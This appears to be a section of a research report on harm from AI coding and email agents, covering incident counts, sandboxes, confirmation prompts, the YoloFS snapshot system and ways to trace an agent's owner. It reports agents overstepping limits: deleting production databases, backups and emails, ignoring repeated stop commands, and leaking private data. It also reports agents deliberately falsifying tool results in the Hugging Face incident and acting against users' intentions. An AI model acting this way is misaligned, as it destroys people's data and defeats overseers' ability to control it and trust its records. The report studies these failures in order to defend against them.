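Incident collections cannot show how risky it is to use an agent, because people do not report the runs that go well. A hundred accidents could come from a thousand runs or from a billion. The collections also cannot show which products are riskier. Claude Code appears in 97 of the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues and Copilot in 28, but Claude Code may have had more users, or users who were more likely to report faults on GitHub. OpenAI described GPT-5.6's deletions as extremely rare, but "a handful" of cases does not give a rate without the number of sessions.

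The number of accidents can rise even while agents become safer. If agents made ten times as many changes and the risk of each change halved, there would be five times as many accidents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. Tools that change something, for example by editing files or sending emails, grew from 27 to 65 per cent of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show how often agents called each tool.

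The share of each kind of harm in a collection of reports is also uncertain, because someone has to notice harm before reporting it. Among the reports in Zhong and colleagues' study that record when users noticed, 83 per cent involved users who noticed immediately. In 8 per cent, the affected user never noticed, and the reports came from security researchers. Users are less likely to notice a copied password than an empty folder, so accidental leaks are probably more common than their share of the reports suggests. But security researchers deliberately look for ways to make agents leak, which raises that share.

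Wang and colleagues checked how much their search had missed. They took a random sample of 280 records that the search had not selected and found that 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search had missed about 230 incidents in total. Each of the 23 fitted one of the 12 kinds of failure they had already identified, so their list of kinds is more reliable than their counts.

Detailed investigations can reveal causes that incident counts cannot. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active during an incident, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether particular training caused the behaviour. Investigators need trustworthy records for this, and records are much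 more useful if the agent cannot alter them. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified, although the ones the investigators saw were obvious trials.

### Narrow permissions

The most direct safeguard is to keep an agent away from things it doesn't need. By default, Codex runs in a sandbox, where it can edit files only in the current project and cannot use the network. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) examined the reports of GPT-5.6 deleting files. One person lost nearly everything on their computer, and another lost a production database, the live database a service depends on. All the deletions happened with full access and no sandbox. This suggests that the sandbox helps, but nobody has published how many sessions ran with and without it.

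A sandbox that confines an agent to the project does not prevent harm within the project. If 42 per cent of the harm in Zhong and colleagues' reports reached outside the project, then about 58 per cent stayed inside.

Permissions can also be too narrow. Sandboxes sometimes block legitimate work, such as running a program's tests, and users who tire of the interruptions turn the sandboxes off. One user turned off a protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The right limits are hard to set in advance because the files an agent needs depend on the task.

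The same applies to passwords and access keys. Wang and colleagues describe a company that gave a coding agent a key for managing web addresses, but the key also allowed it to delete live data. During a routine task, the agent deleted the company's production database and all the backups stored with it in about nine seconds. A key that worked only for web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and a backup that the key could not reach would have preserved a copy of the data.

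A rule typed into the conversation is a much weaker limit. In 38 of the reports studied by Zhong and colleagues, the agent ignored an instruction. In 28, the software had dropped the instruction from the agent's working text when it condensed a long session. A more obedient model would help with the first problem but not the second, because the model no longer has the instruction.

### Confirmation

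Many agents ask the user before they act. This protects people only if they read the question, understand it and have the right to answer it.

User approval played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, a setting known as "YOLO mode", often to avoid answering hundreds of questions in a session. In 31, the agent asked but left out information the user needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Agents would ask fewer questions if they asked only before irreversible steps, provided they can identify those steps.

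The agent in the mail-server case asked for confirmation and received it, but it asked Natalie, who wanted the email gone, instead of Chris, who stood to lose the email account. Confirmation should come from the person who will bear the loss, though that is often impossible when the person is a stranger, like the one on the waiting list.

People may still try to stop an action that nobody approved in advance. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent begin deleting her emails in bulk and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, without success. It permanently deleted more than 200 emails before she reached her computer and shut it down. A stop button that works independently of the conversation would have helped her, but not the company whose data vanished in nine seconds. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which a failure was visible but nobody had time to intervene,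 and in 54 of them the agent was working largely on its own.

### Snapshots and undo

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system that lets an agent act first and keeps its changes reversible. The agent works on what looks like the user's files, but YoloFS stores every change separately and leaves the real files as they were until the user accepts the result. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files it has created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but it cannot accept its own changes.

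To test this, the researchers wrote 11 small projects in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. In one, a command for checking code deleted source files. They compared four agents with a version of Claude Code that used YoloFS, and did not tell any of them to look out for damage.

| Agent | Damage to real files | Asked the user first | Did not run the command | Undid the damage itself | Left the damage for the user to reject |
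|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Codex did no damage because its sandbox blocked each command. Each time, Codex then asked for permission to run the command outside the sandbox. Nothing in the request indicated the hidden effect, so a user might well have agreed.

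Without YoloFS, the model did damage in 10 projects, but the same model detected most of the damage once it had access to a list of changes. When the code checker deleted two files, the model flagged this as unusual for such a tool and restored the previous snapshot. The list compares the files with an earlier state, as the simplest impact penalties do, but it does not penalise the agent for changes that are part of the task.

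In the three projects where the agent accepted the damage, the changes looked like part of the task. One command copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal step. Here the user's files were safe only if the user checked the changes before accepting them, and someone who approves commands without reading them may accept a list of changes without reading it too. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a large project, one deleted file would be much easier to overlook among hundreds of expected changes.

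In 112 simple tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded 99 per cent of the time with YoloFS and 98 per cent without it. With YoloFS, the agent asked the user an average of 0.4 questions per task, down from 0.9, because it no longer had to ask before making changes that the user could reverse.

Ordinary backups are less dependable, since many people do not have them and an agent may be able to delete them. In the reports that record whether the user recovered from the harm, 31 per cent of users recovered easily and 29 per cent recovered with considerable effort. The other 40 per cent permanently lost some or all of their data. A Google agent that was supposed to clear one project's temporary files deleted a whole section of the disk with a command that bypassed the recycle bin.

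### Effects that no undo reaches

Restoring files from a backup does not undo the leak of a password. Changing the password prevents further use of it but does not recover anything already stolen. Some secrets cannot be changed. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, an agent gave someone other than its owner an email containing an invented person's bank details and medical history. A real person could open a new bank account, but their medical history would remain known.

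YoloFS handles secrets differently from other files. It asks the user before an agent reads anything in a protected location, because a snapshot taken afterwards would be useless. The user sees which file the agent is trying to open and can permanently block access to it, whatever command the agent uses.

Other effects occur outside the computer. An agent at an Australian telecommunications company kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake, even while staff were trying to stop it. Stopping the agent could not recover the technicians' lost time, nor could customers of Amazon's cloud service recover 13 hours of lost service.

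People outside the conversation may not know whom to ask for help. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, note that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems but could not tell from the traffic that OpenAI was responsible. The two companies made the connection only when their separate investigations met.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find an agent's owner. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, puts an unusual phrase into something the agent will read, such as a reply to one of its messages. It then asks the company that runs the agent's model to search a short period of its records for that phrase, which leads to the customer's account. In their tests, this identified the right session almost every time when the owner was not trying to hide. The method works only while the agent is still active, and only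 if its model runs on the servers of a company that keeps such records. It can stop a flood of unwanted messages only after some people have already received them.
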